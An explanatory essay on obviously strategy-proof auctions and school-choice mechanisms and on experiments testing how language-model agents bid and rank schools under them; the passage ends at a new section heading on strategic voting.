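A seller whose bidders make mistakes can change her auction's format or the way she explains it, while keeping the rule for who wins and what they pay. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, bid an average of $5.30 below its value in the sealed second-price auctions that Zhu and colleagues ran. When the same model only had to decide whether to stay in as the price rose, the average gap was 30 cents.

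Economists first noticed this effect in people. In a 1987 laboratory experiment, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin had each subject play one auction format 30 times. In ascending auctions, the final price equalled the second-highest value, as theory predicts, 76 percent of the time. In sealed second-price auctions, this happened at most 20 percent of the time, even with practice. Yet the two formats are equivalent in theory, because deciding when to leave an ascending auction amounts to choosing a bid.

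### When honesty is obviously safe

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, gave a definition that separates the two formats. Compare honest play with any other strategy, and find the points where the two first call for different actions. Honesty is obviously dominant if, at each of these points, the best result that could follow from departing is no better than the worst result that could follow from staying honest:

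$$\sup_{h \in I,\; S_{-i}} u_i(h, S_i', S_{-i}, \theta_i) \;\le\; \inf_{h \in I,\; S_{-i}} u_i(h, S_i, S_{-i}, \theta_i)$$

Here $S_i$ is the honest strategy, $S_i'$ is the alternative, and $I$ is a point where they first differ. $h$ stands for any course of play that could have led to that point, and $S_{-i}$ for any strategies the other participants might use. If the game has random moves, the comparison covers those too. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof when honesty is obviously dominant for every participant and every type.

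Suppose Ana values an item at 10 and the price on the clock is 6. If she leaves, she gets zero. If she stays and plans to leave at 10, she either wins at a price of at most 10 or leaves with nothing, so she can't do worse than if she left now. Once the price has passed 10, leaving still gets her zero, and staying gets her zero at best. In both cases, she can choose without thinking about what Ben or Chloe will do.

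In the sealed auction, Ana makes only one decision, so that is where bidding 10 and bidding 11 first differ. The auction fails the test because a bid of 11 might win at a price of 3 and earn her 7, which is more than the zero she would earn if a bid of 10 lost. A bid of 11 wins at 3 only if the highest rival bid is 3, and a bid of 10 would then win at 3 too, but Ana can see this only by comparing the results of her two bids for each possible rival bid.

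Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if a participant could recognise it as dominant while knowing only the possible results of each action, and not how those results depend on what the others do. A bidder with only that knowledge can't tell a second-price auction from a third-price one, because in both a sealed bid either wins at a price no higher than the bid or loses and costs nothing. GPT-4o bid 88 percent of its value in both formats, as if it couldn't tell them apart.

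Another theorem in the same paper covers organisers who can make each participant only promises that she can check for herself. The outcomes they can secure are exactly those that have an obviously strategy-proof version. In a clock auction, for example, the auctioneer can promise Ana that the price will only rise, that she may leave at any time for free, and that she will pay the current price if she wins. Ana should then stay until the price reaches 10, even if she suspects that Ben doesn't exist. In a sealed auction, Ana can check only that she pays no more than her bid. The auctioneer could invent a rival bid of 9.99 without breaking that promise, so Ana has a reason to bid less than 10.

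Obvious strategy-proofness also gives some protection against collusion. No coalition can depart from honesty in a way that makes every member strictly better off, because obvious dominance rules out any gain for the first member to depart. This protection doesn't prevent the bidding ring between Ana and Ben, because Ben gains only when Ana pays him outside the auction.

### Contingencies, later steps and beliefs

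Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, treats case-by-case comparison as one of three demands a mechanism can make on participants. A clock auction removes this demand even when the rest of the mechanism is very complicated. As part of a spectrum auction completed in 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights, offering each station less and less until it sold or left. Software had to work out whether the stations still on the air could all get channels without interfering with one another, a problem with up to 2.7 million constraints. Most stations could not have checked the result, but they didn't need to, because a station that could leave at any time and keep its rights could see that it should stay in while the offer exceeded what those rights were worth to it.

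Even an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can require participants to plan their own later moves, which can be difficult. In a chess position where White can force a win, the winning line is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win, the best result possible. Strong players still miss such lines because they would have to plan many moves ahead. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan therefore proposed a stricter standard that limits how far ahead a participant must look. In a clock auction, looking one step ahead is enough. At a price of 1, Ana can plan to stay now and leave at 2, which is at least as good as leaving now. At 2, she can plan to stay and leave at 3, and she continues this way until the price reaches 10.

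Other mechanisms make participants guess what others believe. Suppose a buyer and a seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. The seller's best price depends on what the buyer will write, which depends on what the buyer expects the seller to write, and so on. If the seller instead sets the price and the buyer can only accept or refuse, the buyer accepts any price below her value, so the seller just has to estimate that value. Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li call mechanisms strategically simple when participants can choose well using only their beliefs about one another's preferences.

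Honest reporting in a second-price auction requires no beliefs about rivals and no planning, so in theory only comparing cases should be difficult. Zhu and colleagues used this division to design their experiments on language models.

### Four models on a clock

They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, choosing models that understood the task but still made mistakes. Each auction had three bidders with whole-dollar values drawn independently from 0 to 49. In the clock auction, the price rose in steps of 50 cents, and bidders couldn't see when a rival left.

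The same four models played students in a school-choice procedure. The table gives their average bid minus value in the auctions and their errors in school choice.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock | Ranking error | Ranking error with payoff tree | Wrong answers to sequential questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 5.8% | 2.0% | 16 of 194 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0 of 179 |
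| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0 of 188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 2.6% | 1.4% | 3 of 210 |

All four models bid closer to their value in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid auction, as Shah and colleagues had earlier found for GPT-4o. The model with the least accurate sealed bids improved most. Overbids and underbids can cancel out in an average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's sealed bids were actually about 2 dollars from its value. But absolute errors were also smaller in the clock auction. Losing bidders dropped out within 0.33 to 1.16 dollars of their value on average, depending on the model, while sealed bids missed by 3.20 dollars.

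That comparison makes the clock auction look slightly better than it should, because we never see how long the winner would have stayed, and losers tend to have lower values. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the two losers' values average three quarters of the overall mean. A model that shaded every bid by the same fraction would therefore appear to make errors a quarter smaller in the clock auction, which is far too little to explain the difference.

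It is less certain which feature of the clock helps. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested the format's features separately with human subjects. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, people bid better when they saw a clock and when they learned of rivals' exits, but bidding step by step had no significant effect of its own. The models got no information about exits, so this can't explain their improvement. The improvement could still come from the visible price, the yes-or-no question or the safety of each step.

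### School choice and a misleading zero

The school-choice experiment used student-proposing deferred acceptance. Each student applies to the first school on her list. Each school tentatively keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice and may displace someone there. The places become final when nobody is rejected.

Each market had four students and four schools with one place each. The prompt gave the student's true ranking, her priority at each school and a list of the schools that most applicants seemed to favour. An honest student has no use for the list, but it gave the models something to strategise about. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of the six pairs of schools that each submitted ranking put in the wrong order. The average was 4.2 percent, or about one swapped pair in every four rankings.

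They compared this with a sequential version that Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015) devised in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*. It asks a student who has top priority at some school whether that school is her favourite among those left. Answering honestly is obviously safe, because if she says yes, she gets the school immediately, and if she says no and keeps answering honestly, she gets one she likes at least as much.

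The May draft of *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) reported near-perfect play in the sequential version, based on a recorded ranking error of zero for all four models. The September draft withdrew that interpretation. Measuring a ranking error requires at least two schools to compare, but a student who accepts the first school offered leaves a record of only one. If her favourite is y and she wrongly accepts w, the analysis sees only w and scores her error as zero. Wrongly rejecting a school may also go unrecorded.

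When Zhu and colleagues scored every answer separately, Claude 3.5 Haiku had 16 wrong answers out of 194, or 8.2 percent. Gemma had 3 out of 210, and the other two models had none. These figures can't show whether the sequential version reduced errors, because wrong answers and wrongly ordered pairs are different units. Even zero errors in 179 answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.7 percent, or higher, because answers from the same market are not independent.

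Some of these mistakes were probably harmless. In 13 of Claude's 16 mistakes, it answered no when the truth was yes, and the procedure often gives a student another chance after a no. In this market, student A had top priority at schools w and y, and student B had top priority at x and z. If A answers first and wrongly denies that w is her favourite, nobody can take w before her next turn. B is less protected, because A may take x if B wrongly denies that it is her favourite.

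### Why most school systems can't use the sequential version

The experiment worked only because the schools' priorities were unusually similar. All four schools ranked A and B above C and D, and differed only in the order within each pair. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved that for general priorities, no procedure that always produces a stable matching is obviously strategy-proof. A matching is stable when no student and school would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

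To see why, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are applying to schools X, Y and Z. X ranks them Ana, Ben, Chloe; Y ranks them Ben, Chloe, Ana; and Z ranks them Chloe, Ana, Ben. Ana's true preference order is Y, X, Z.

- If Ana is honest, Ben's order is Z, Y, X and Chloe's is Y, X, Z, then Chloe beats Ana at Y, and Ana ends up at X.
- If Ana pretends that her order is Z, Y, X, and Ben and Chloe both have the order X, Z, Y, then Ben keeps X, Chloe moves to Z and displaces Ana, and Ana ends up at Y, her true favourite.

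The lie didn't help her, because in the second case honesty would have got her Y as well. But the best result of lying beats the worst result of honesty, so the test fails. Breaking the procedure into smaller questions doesn't fix this, because some student still has to give the first informative answer. The example is symmetrical, so whoever does is in Ana's position. In a large market with random priorities, such a trio almost certainly exists.

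*Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof* (Thomas, 2020) identifies exactly which priorities allow an obviously strategy-proof version. Schools may disagree about the order within pairs of neighbouring students, as in the experiment. Where they disagree about more than that, all but two of the schools must rank the students concerned identically, and those two may differ only in a fixed pattern of swapped neighbours. A district that gives priority to siblings or to families living nearby will rarely meet these conditions, so it usually can't offer an obviously strategy-proof version, though it can change how it explains deferred acceptance.

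Ashlagi and Gonczarowski suspected that better explanations might not help either. Gonczarowski's later work is more hopeful.

### Explaining why honesty is safe

*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) proposes describing a mechanism to one participant at a time, in two steps. The other participants' reports determine a menu of results she could get, and she then receives whichever one she ranked highest. Her report can't change the menu, so she has no reason to rank anything but her favourite first. For deferred acceptance, the menu comes from a hypothetical run without her in which the schools make the offers. It contains every school that ranks her above the student the school would get in that run. The usual description, in which students apply to schools and schools reject some of them, contains no such menu, and the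 paper proves that no slight change to that description could add one.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested several descriptions on 542 people, each grouped with three computerised students. After training on the usual description, 76 percent calculated an outcome correctly on their first attempt, but they scored only 56 percent on a test of whether they understood that honesty was safe. People who had received almost no explanation scored 54 percent. Those given a full menu description, including how to calculate the menu, scored only 58 percent, while those given just the two steps, without the calculation, scored 71 percent.

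Behaviour changed much less. The share of honest rankings varied from 48 percent with almost no explanation to 59 percent with the two-step menu. Understanding still seemed to matter for individuals. Most people who scored above roughly 75 to 80 percent on the test ranked honestly 80 to 100 percent of the time. Below that level, a higher score made little difference.

The language models responded much more strongly to a short explanation. When Zhu and colleagues added a few sentences to the usual description of deferred acceptance, beginning "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate", the average ranking error fell from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. In auctions, they similarly told bidders that their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, and the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95.

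A longer aid, called a payoff tree, showed what could happen after each choice. For an auction, it had one path where the bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and another where the bidder loses and pays nothing. With this aid, the average bid rose from 2.67 dollars below value to 1.13 dollars below, and ranking errors fell from 4.2 to 1.7 percent. The auction version also included a statement that the bid doesn't set the payment, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tree itself.

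The auction results are less certain than their size suggests. Both improvements in absolute bid error are statistically significant on their own, but they narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold once the researchers correct for all twenty interventions they tried. The researchers tested the safety statement for schools only in markets with similar priorities, so districts with other priorities would need their own test.

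Prompts that asked for more thinking mostly made the models' decisions worse. Zhu and colleagues asked some models to consider where they would apply if their first choice rejected them, and whether this should affect their ranking. It should not affect the ranking, but the average ranking error rose from 4.2 to 7.8 percent, and Gemma's rose from 2.6 to 12.7 percent. Asking models to look two rejections ahead raised the average to 5.1 percent. Asking them what the other students expected them to do raised it to 9.1 percent, and the same kind of question in auctions moved the average bid from 2.67 to 3.47 dollars below value. The researchers suspect that these prompts give a model more to strategise about without helping it see that strategising is pointless.

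One prompt about beliefs did reduce the average error, from 3.16 to 2.13 dollars. Bidders were told that everyone was rational and that everyone knew this, and were asked whether all rational bidders would settle on the same strategy. The question may have helped by implying that a single best strategy exists.

Instructions about risk caused the most errors in school choice. Models with a cautious persona ranked about 19 percent of school pairs in the wrong order, and in auctions their average error rose from 3.20 to 4.71 dollars. Honest bidding is optimal for anyone who prefers more money to less, however cautious she is. A user who tells her agent to be careful with her money could therefore end up with worse bids and no less risk of overpaying.

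### Better bids without better reasons

Before each sealed bid, the model wrote a plan, usually about 70 words long. When a plan named an amount, it was a reliable guide to the actual bid, with a correlation between 0.97 and 0.99 for every model. If explanations and decisions match this closely, it seems natural to judge an agent's competence by its explanations.

Zhu and colleagues tested this idea by searching nearly 22,000 plans for phrases that would indicate understanding of the rules. The safety statement cut bidding errors by more than a third, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated that the bid doesn't set the price. With the payoff tree, errors fell by 60 percent, while the share of plans that mentioned the second-price rule stayed at 33 percent.

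A third prompt, by contrast, changed bidders' plans but hardly changed their bids. It asked them to think through the worst case for each bid, and the share of plans that did so rose from 2 to 43 percent, while the average error fell only from 3.24 to 3.07 dollars. Asking bidders what their rivals would do raised the share of plans that discussed rivals from 28 to 43 percent and made the bids worse. None of the twenty interventions improved both the bids and the language it targeted.

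An auditor who graded these agents on how well they explained themselves would have recommended the worst-case prompt and judged the safety statement useless. She could still learn from the plans what an agent was about to bid, but to find out whether it bids well, she would have to test it in auctions where she assigned the values.

The evidence is limited because keyword searches miss paraphrases, and a second language model that labelled a sample of the plans agreed only moderately with the keyword categories. The models may also have understood more than they put into 70 words. The researchers did not score the explanations from school choice. But an auditor faces the same limits, since she too sees only the text.

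Formal derivations don't reliably prevent bidding errors. Claude Sonnet 5 often wrote one before bidding, and those bids missed its value by $1.55 on average, while its other bids had no error. Its mistaken first-price derivations accounted for the entire difference. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also wrote many proofs, and their error was zero with or without one.

### Does simplicity still matter when errors are rare?

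The four newer models' sealed bids were only about 3 cents off to begin with, and neither the safety statement nor the payoff tree improved them. A second language model classified 45 percent of the newer models' plans as explaining why honest bidding is safe, compared with 2.7 percent for the older four, so these prompts mostly repeated reasoning the newer models already produced.

Simplifying can even backfire. The "price to win" wording that misled Claude Sonnet 5 was a menu description, written to make it easier to see that honest bidding is best. The older models didn't benefit from it either. Sonnet 5's sealed bids matched its value exactly under the standard wording. In the clock auction, it dropped out an average of 49 cents from its value under one wording of the rules, and 2.12 dollars from it under another written for bidders with related values. A clock auction also requires many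 more responses than a sealed bid. With 50-cent steps, a bidder who values the item at 25 dollars may have to respond about 50 times.

A seller who knows that all her bidders use strong models therefore has little reason to choose a clock auction to prevent mistakes. But she will seldom know this, because some users will pick cheaper models, which are the ones that the clock and the safety statement helped. Her bidders may also prefer a clock because, although GPT-5 can prove that honest bidding is optimal in a second-price auction, it can't check from a sealed bid whether the seller is really running one.

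## Truthful rankings in matching markets

Language models submit honest rankings more often than people do, at least in small markets with deferred acceptance. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested two models in markets that other researchers had used with human subjects. About 95 percent of the models' rankings were honest, compared with roughly 55 percent of people's. The models did less well under top trading cycles, which is also strategy-proof, and under a third procedure their dishonest rankings often got them worse places.

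### One market under two rules

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are applying to schools X, Y and Z, which have one place each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ranking | X | Y | Z |
| Ben's ranking | Y | X | Z |
| Chloe's ranking | X | Y | Z |
| X's priorities | Ben | Chloe | Ana |
| Y's priorities | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| Z's priorities | Ana | Ben | Chloe |

Under deferred acceptance, a school holds an applicant only until a better one comes along:

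1. Ana and Chloe apply to X, and Ben applies to Y. X holds Chloe and rejects Ana.
2. Ana applies to Y, which prefers her to Ben and rejects him.
3. Ben applies to X, which prefers him to Chloe and rejects her.
4. Chloe applies to Y, which keeps Ana.
5. Chloe applies to Z, and everyone now has a place.

Ana goes to Y, Ben to X and Chloe to Z. Ana lost nothing by trying for X first, because Y could still drop Ben for her.

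The Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools once used, makes every acceptance final. In the first round X takes Chloe and Y takes Ben. Ana then finds Y full and ends up at Z, her last choice. If she had falsely ranked Y first, Y would have taken her ahead of Ben, and she would have got her second choice.

Ana's lie leaves Ben worse off. He finds X full and drops to Z, though he could have protected himself by ranking X first, since he has top priority there. If Ana and Ben both lie in this way, all three students get the same places as under deferred acceptance. But Ana and Ben have to study everyone's rankings and priorities to get those places by lying, while under deferred acceptance they only have to rank schools honestly. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey, reports that people widely manipulate rules that can reward lying, both in laboratories and in real admissions,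 and that this often harms less informed families.

### Stability, efficiency and three more mechanisms

Boston's outcome under honest rankings is not stable, because Ana and Y would both rather have each other than what they got. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching when the rankings are honest.

A matching is efficient for the proposing side, here the students, if no other matching would help one student without hurting another. Deferred acceptance does not always produce such a matching. Ana and Ben would both get their first choice if they swapped places, and Chloe would stay at Z. But Chloe could then object that X ranks her above Ana. No matching in this market is both stable and efficient for the students. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) cites an estimate that about 4,300 New York eighth graders could have had a school they preferred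 in 2006–7 without hurting anyone else.

Top trading cycles produces an efficient matching, but not always a stable one. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority. Ana points to X, X to Ben, Ben to Y, and Y back to Ana. Each student in such a loop gets the school she points to and leaves, and the process repeats with the remaining students and schools. Ana gets X, Ben gets Y, and Chloe gets Z. The mechanism is strategy-proof because any chain of pointing that leads to Ana stays in place until she leaves, so she loses nothing by ranking her favourite first.

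Random serial dictatorship ignores the schools' priorities. A computer puts the students in random order, and each student in turn gets her favourite among the places left. Her ranking can't affect what is left when her turn comes, so the mechanism is strategy-proof, as its usual description makes clear.

Onur Kesten proposed efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance in 2010. It identifies students who temporarily held a place, kept someone else out, and then lost it. Chloe did this at X. Her hold pushed Ana to Y, Ana pushed Ben to X, and Ben pushed Chloe out. The procedure deletes X from Chloe's list and starts again. Ana now gets X, Ben gets Y, and Chloe still gets Z, so she is no worse off. Kesten's original version deletes X only if she consents.

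| Mechanism | Ana, Ben, Chloe get | Stable | Efficient for students | Strategy-proof for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Y, X, Z | yes | no | yes |
| Boston | Z, Y, X | no | yes | no |
| Top trading cycles | X, Y, Z | no | yes | yes |
| Random serial dictatorship | depends on the draw | no | yes, once the order is drawn | yes |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | X, Y, Z | no | yes | no |

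The columns for stability and efficiency assume honest rankings and describe what each mechanism guarantees in every market.

*Regret Free Truth Telling in School Choice with Consent* (Chen and Möller, 2022) studies the weaker guarantee that efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance provides. An honest student who sees only the outcome can never be sure that a particular lie would have served her better, although such a lie may exist.

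### The experiment with agents

Hoshino and colleagues registered seven hypotheses before collecting data. They expected mechanisms to produce more stable and more efficient matchings than free negotiation, and each mechanism to show the properties it has in theory. They also expected more honesty under strategy-proof mechanisms than under the others. They predicted that agents would be more honest than people under deferred acceptance, but less honest than people under the efficiency-adjusted form, because agents would notice that it can be manipulated.

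The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning setting at "none", and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every market had five applicants and five places. Each applicant's prompt gave its true ranking, told it to get a place as high on that ranking as possible, and explained the rules without naming the mechanism or mentioning a dominant strategy. Each applicant also saw everyone else's preferences and priorities. The researchers chose full information because it makes manipulation easiest and is therefore the hardest test of the mechanisms.

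The researchers described the same problem in three ways, as matching job seekers with companies, students with high schools, or parents with nurseries. They used five sets of preferences. In the first, all schools have the same priority order. In the second, priorities vary, but efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance has nothing to adjust and nobody can manipulate it. The other three come from Cerrone and colleagues' human experiment, and in two of them a participant can gain by lying under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. With five mechanisms and two kinds of negotiation, this makes 210 combinations, each run 100 times.

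### Free negotiation against centralized matching

In the negotiation markets, the companies or schools were agents too. Each side sent the other one message per round, for up to 30 rounds, and an applicant could formally apply at any point. The computer paired the agents at random in each round of the passive version, while applicants chose whom to approach in the active version.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86 percent of runs in every combination, while passive negotiation did so in at most 60 percent. Active negotiation was mostly below 70 percent, although it reached 99 or 100 percent in three combinations. The gap was larger for efficiency, with random serial dictatorship efficient in at least 99 percent of runs and passive negotiation in at most 46 percent. Active negotiation came closest to random serial dictatorship with GPT-5.2 on the second set of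 preferences, where 84 to 93 percent of matchings were efficient, depending on the framing.

These results support the hypotheses about negotiation, but the protocol probably made negotiation perform worse than it could. Once a company accepted an applicant, both left the market. Neither could switch, even after finding a better partner who also wanted to, so early acceptances were as final as in the Boston mechanism. The centralized markets also had fewer ways to fail, because the computer applied the companies' true priorities. Real companies would have their own agents, and deferred acceptance isn't strategy-proof for companies.

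*From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) is more favourable to decentralized matching. In its simulated Chinese marriage market, language model agents evaluate only the people they meet and learn from experience who is likely to accept them. The study reports a good balance of welfare and stability compared with both classical and decentralized alternatives. It cites earlier work by Axtell and Kimbrough, who let people rematch and found higher average welfare than under deferred acceptance, but stability was not guaranteed. Deferred acceptance requires everyone to submit rankings in advance, which is reasonable when they are ranking five schools but not when they are ranking every possible spouse in a city.

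### Are agents more honest than people?

The table compares the share of honest rankings in three experiments. The figures for agents are averages over the two sets of preferences where a participant can gain by lying under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism.

| Participants | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted form |
|---|---|---|
| Agents (Hoshino and colleagues) | 95% | 87% |
| Students (Cerrone and colleagues) | 45–55% | 65–70% |
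| Parents (Freer and colleagues) | 26% | 29% |

Agents were more honest than the students under both mechanisms, which contradicts the prediction for the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. As theory suggests, agents were more honest under the strategy-proof mechanism than under the efficiency-adjusted one, which can be manipulated. The students were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. Cerrone and colleagues suspect that the students found it too complicated to manipulate, so they reported their preferences truthfully.

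The size of the agents' lead depends on which people they are compared with. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, note that earlier studies of deferred acceptance found honesty rates from 16 percent to more than 90 percent. The parents in their experiment ranked schools only once and did not know one another's full preferences, whereas Cerrone's students played 20 rounds with full information. The parents' honesty rates under standard and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance were statistically indistinguishable, so people may not generally be more honest under the efficiency-adjusted form. Hoshino's agents also faced a version that deletes schools without asking for consent. Cerrone and colleagues found less honesty in that version than in the voluntary ones, so the fairest human comparison is probably below 70 percent.

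In the published prompts, the appendix prints the rules of the efficiency-adjusted mechanism under both headings, including the one for deferred acceptance. If the agents had received identical rules, they should have been about equally honest. They were significantly more honest under deferred acceptance in almost every combination, so the mistake is probably in the appendix and not in the experiment.

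The wording of the scenario alone also affected honesty and efficiency. Under the same rules and preferences, agents were significantly less honest in the job market than in the two school markets, mainly because of GPT-5.2. The share of efficient matchings was 60 percent in the job market and 67 percent in the school markets.

### Less honesty under top trading cycles

Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked honestly only 70 to 90 percent of the time in most of its markets. It was usually more honest under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, where lying can improve an agent's match. GPT-5.2 was usually more honest under top trading cycles. Both models ranked honestly 99 to 100 percent of the time under random serial dictatorship.

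The misreports made top trading cycles less efficient, and efficiency is the reason a designer would choose it. In some job markets, fewer than half of its matchings were efficient. For two of the sets of preferences, honest rankings would have produced an efficient matching under deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. Deferred acceptance produced efficient matchings most often in those cases because more of its applicants were honest, even though it is the only one of the three that doesn't guarantee efficiency. The other two did better where deferred acceptance could not be efficient even with honest rankings.

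### Lies that paid and lies that didn't

Under the Boston mechanism, agents often lied and usually benefited. With the third set of preferences, the fifth applicant gets its last choice if everyone is honest, but it can get its fourth choice by ranking that school first, because it has higher priority there than the rival who applies. This agent frequently misreported its preferences and often got a better place. People seem to find such lies harder to work out. Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, gave human subjects more information about the procedures and about good strategies. They became more honest under deferred acceptance but no better at finding equilibrium strategies under Boston.

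Agents that lied under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism often got worse places, even in markets where a profitable lie exists. The fourth set of preferences shows how hard such a lie can be to find. The second applicant's true order is schools 5, 1, 2, 4, 3, and she gets school 2, her third choice, if she reports it truthfully. An obvious lie is to rank school 4 first, because she has top priority there, but then she gets only her fourth choice.

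She does much better by ranking school 4 second, behind her true favourite:

1. School 5 rejects her in favour of a student whom school 4 has turned away.
2. She applies to school 4 and displaces the student it was holding.
3. That student's hold has now kept others out for nothing, so the procedure deletes school 4 from his list and starts again.
4. School 4 now takes the student who had beaten her at school 5, and she gets school 5, her first choice.

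An agent has to follow the procedure through two complete runs to find this lie. An agent that knows only that priorities matter is likely to try ranking the safe school first and end up worse off.

Hoshino and colleagues measured a lie's success by comparing the liar's place with the one it would have had if everyone had been honest. This can misjudge whether a lie helped, which depends on what the liar would have got by being honest while the others' reports stayed the same. For example, if Ana and Ben both lie under the Boston mechanism, Ben gets X, his second choice. The comparison counts him as worse off because he would have got Y if everyone had been honest. But given Ana's lie, honesty would have left him at Z, so lying helped him. This problem is probably smaller for the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, because most of the other applicants were honest.

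### Misread rules, habit or too much strategy?

Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents failed to understand the efficiency-adjusted rules or reasoned too much about strategy. Difficulty with complicated rules would explain why agents were so honest under random serial dictatorship and less honest under top trading cycles, especially since GPT-5.2 had its reasoning switched off. It doesn't explain why they were nearly as honest under deferred acceptance, which also takes many steps, as under random serial dictatorship.

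The models may have recognised deferred acceptance. In their written thoughts, agents sometimes named a mechanism or its dominant strategy, though the prompt had mentioned neither. The printed instructions for the efficiency-adjusted mechanism begin with a full description of deferred acceptance, so a model that recognised it could have followed the standard advice to rank truthfully, which isn't always right for the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. This might explain why Gemini was more truthful under that mechanism than under top trading cycles, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

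Some of the honesty could also be habit, since copying the list in the prompt is the easiest thing to do. Guillen and Veszteg (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, tested this in people by reversing deferred acceptance, so that the computer sends applications from the bottom of each list upwards. The best report is then the true ranking in reverse order. Under the ordinary rules, 68 percent of subjects submitted their true ranking. Under the reversed rules, only 16 percent reversed their list, and 31 percent still submitted their true ranking. For top trading cycles, 46 percent were honest under the ordinary rules. Under the reversed rules, 26 percent found the best report and 22 percent still submitted their true ranking. They conclude that about half of the honest rankings under the ordinary rules came from people following a default.

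Habit can't fully explain the agents' truthfulness, because the same models often lied under the Boston mechanism. It may still account for part of the 95 percent under deferred acceptance. Testing language models on the reversed mechanisms would be cheap, and an agent that merely copies its list would fail immediately.

Too much strategic reasoning could also have caused the harmful lies, and Freer and colleagues found signs of this in people. Subjects who scored higher on a reasoning test lied more under every mechanism. They also tended to get worse places under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, though the statistical evidence for this is uneven. Repeating the experiment with GPT-5.2's reasoning switched on would help distinguish too much reasoning from a misreading of the rules, because a model that had only misread them should improve.

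A designer can use the results without knowing the cause. In Freer's experiment, no lie under deferred acceptance improved anyone's place, and most changed nothing. The agents' markets were probably stable for a similar reason. If each of five agents is honest 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five are honest in only 77 percent of runs, yet deferred acceptance produced stable matchings in at least 86 percent of runs in every combination. Deferred acceptance also limits the damage from a confused agent, but not from one that a rival has persuaded to rank its last choice first.

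### Can models carry out the algorithms?

To lie profitably, an agent has to predict what the mechanism will do with the lie. Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, tested whether models could carry out deferred acceptance. They gave seven models complete preference lists for both sides of a market and asked for the stable matching that is best for the proposers. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of answers that were stable. The first number in each cell is for random preferences, and the second is for markets where everyone on one side has the same ranking, which makes the problem much easier.

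| Model | 10 per side | 20 per side | 50 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 / 98 | 90 / 88 | 8 / 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 / 98 | 42 / 86 | 0 / 54 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 96 | 68 / 80 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen-QwQ-32B | 76 / 90 | 14 / 34 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The models needed little instruction. All of them mentioned deferred acceptance without prompting, and adding its steps to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average only from 68 to 71 percent. Gemini also answered 99.7 percent of simple questions about the preference lists correctly. But even rare errors add up over the many steps of a large market. With 50 participants on each side and random rankings, deferred acceptance takes around 200 proposals, so a model that handles each one correctly 99 percent of the time would handle all of them correctly only about 13 percent of the time.

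Repairing a matching was no easier for the models than producing one. Each test began with a stable matching of 50 participants per side, in which two partners were swapped so that exactly one pair, with one member from each side, preferred each other to their assigned partners. That pair made up 2 percent of the participants. After DeepSeek-R1 tried to repair the matching, 15 percent of participants belonged to such pairs, and after o3-mini tried, 44 percent did. Training on worked examples raised Qwen-QwQ-32B's success rate to 100 percent in markets with 10 and 20 participants per side but left it at zero in markets with 50.

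Hosseini and colleagues take these failures as a reason to doubt that language models can represent people in markets that depend on preferences. This seems too pessimistic for a strategy-proof mechanism, because ordinary software can compute the matching and the agent only has to pass on its principal's ranking. The failures matter more under the Boston or efficiency-adjusted mechanism, where an agent trying to gain by lying has to work out the consequences of each possible lie.

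These models date from early 2025. An agent in late 2026 can write a short program to run the procedure instead of working through it by reasoning alone. Five schools allow only 120 possible rankings, so an agent that knows the other applicants' lists can test every ranking and find the false one that gets the second applicant into school 5. The efficiency-adjusted mechanism would then depend on keeping those lists secret to prevent this kind of manipulation. Under deferred acceptance, the same search would never find a ranking that beats the honest one.

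## Strategic voting by language models

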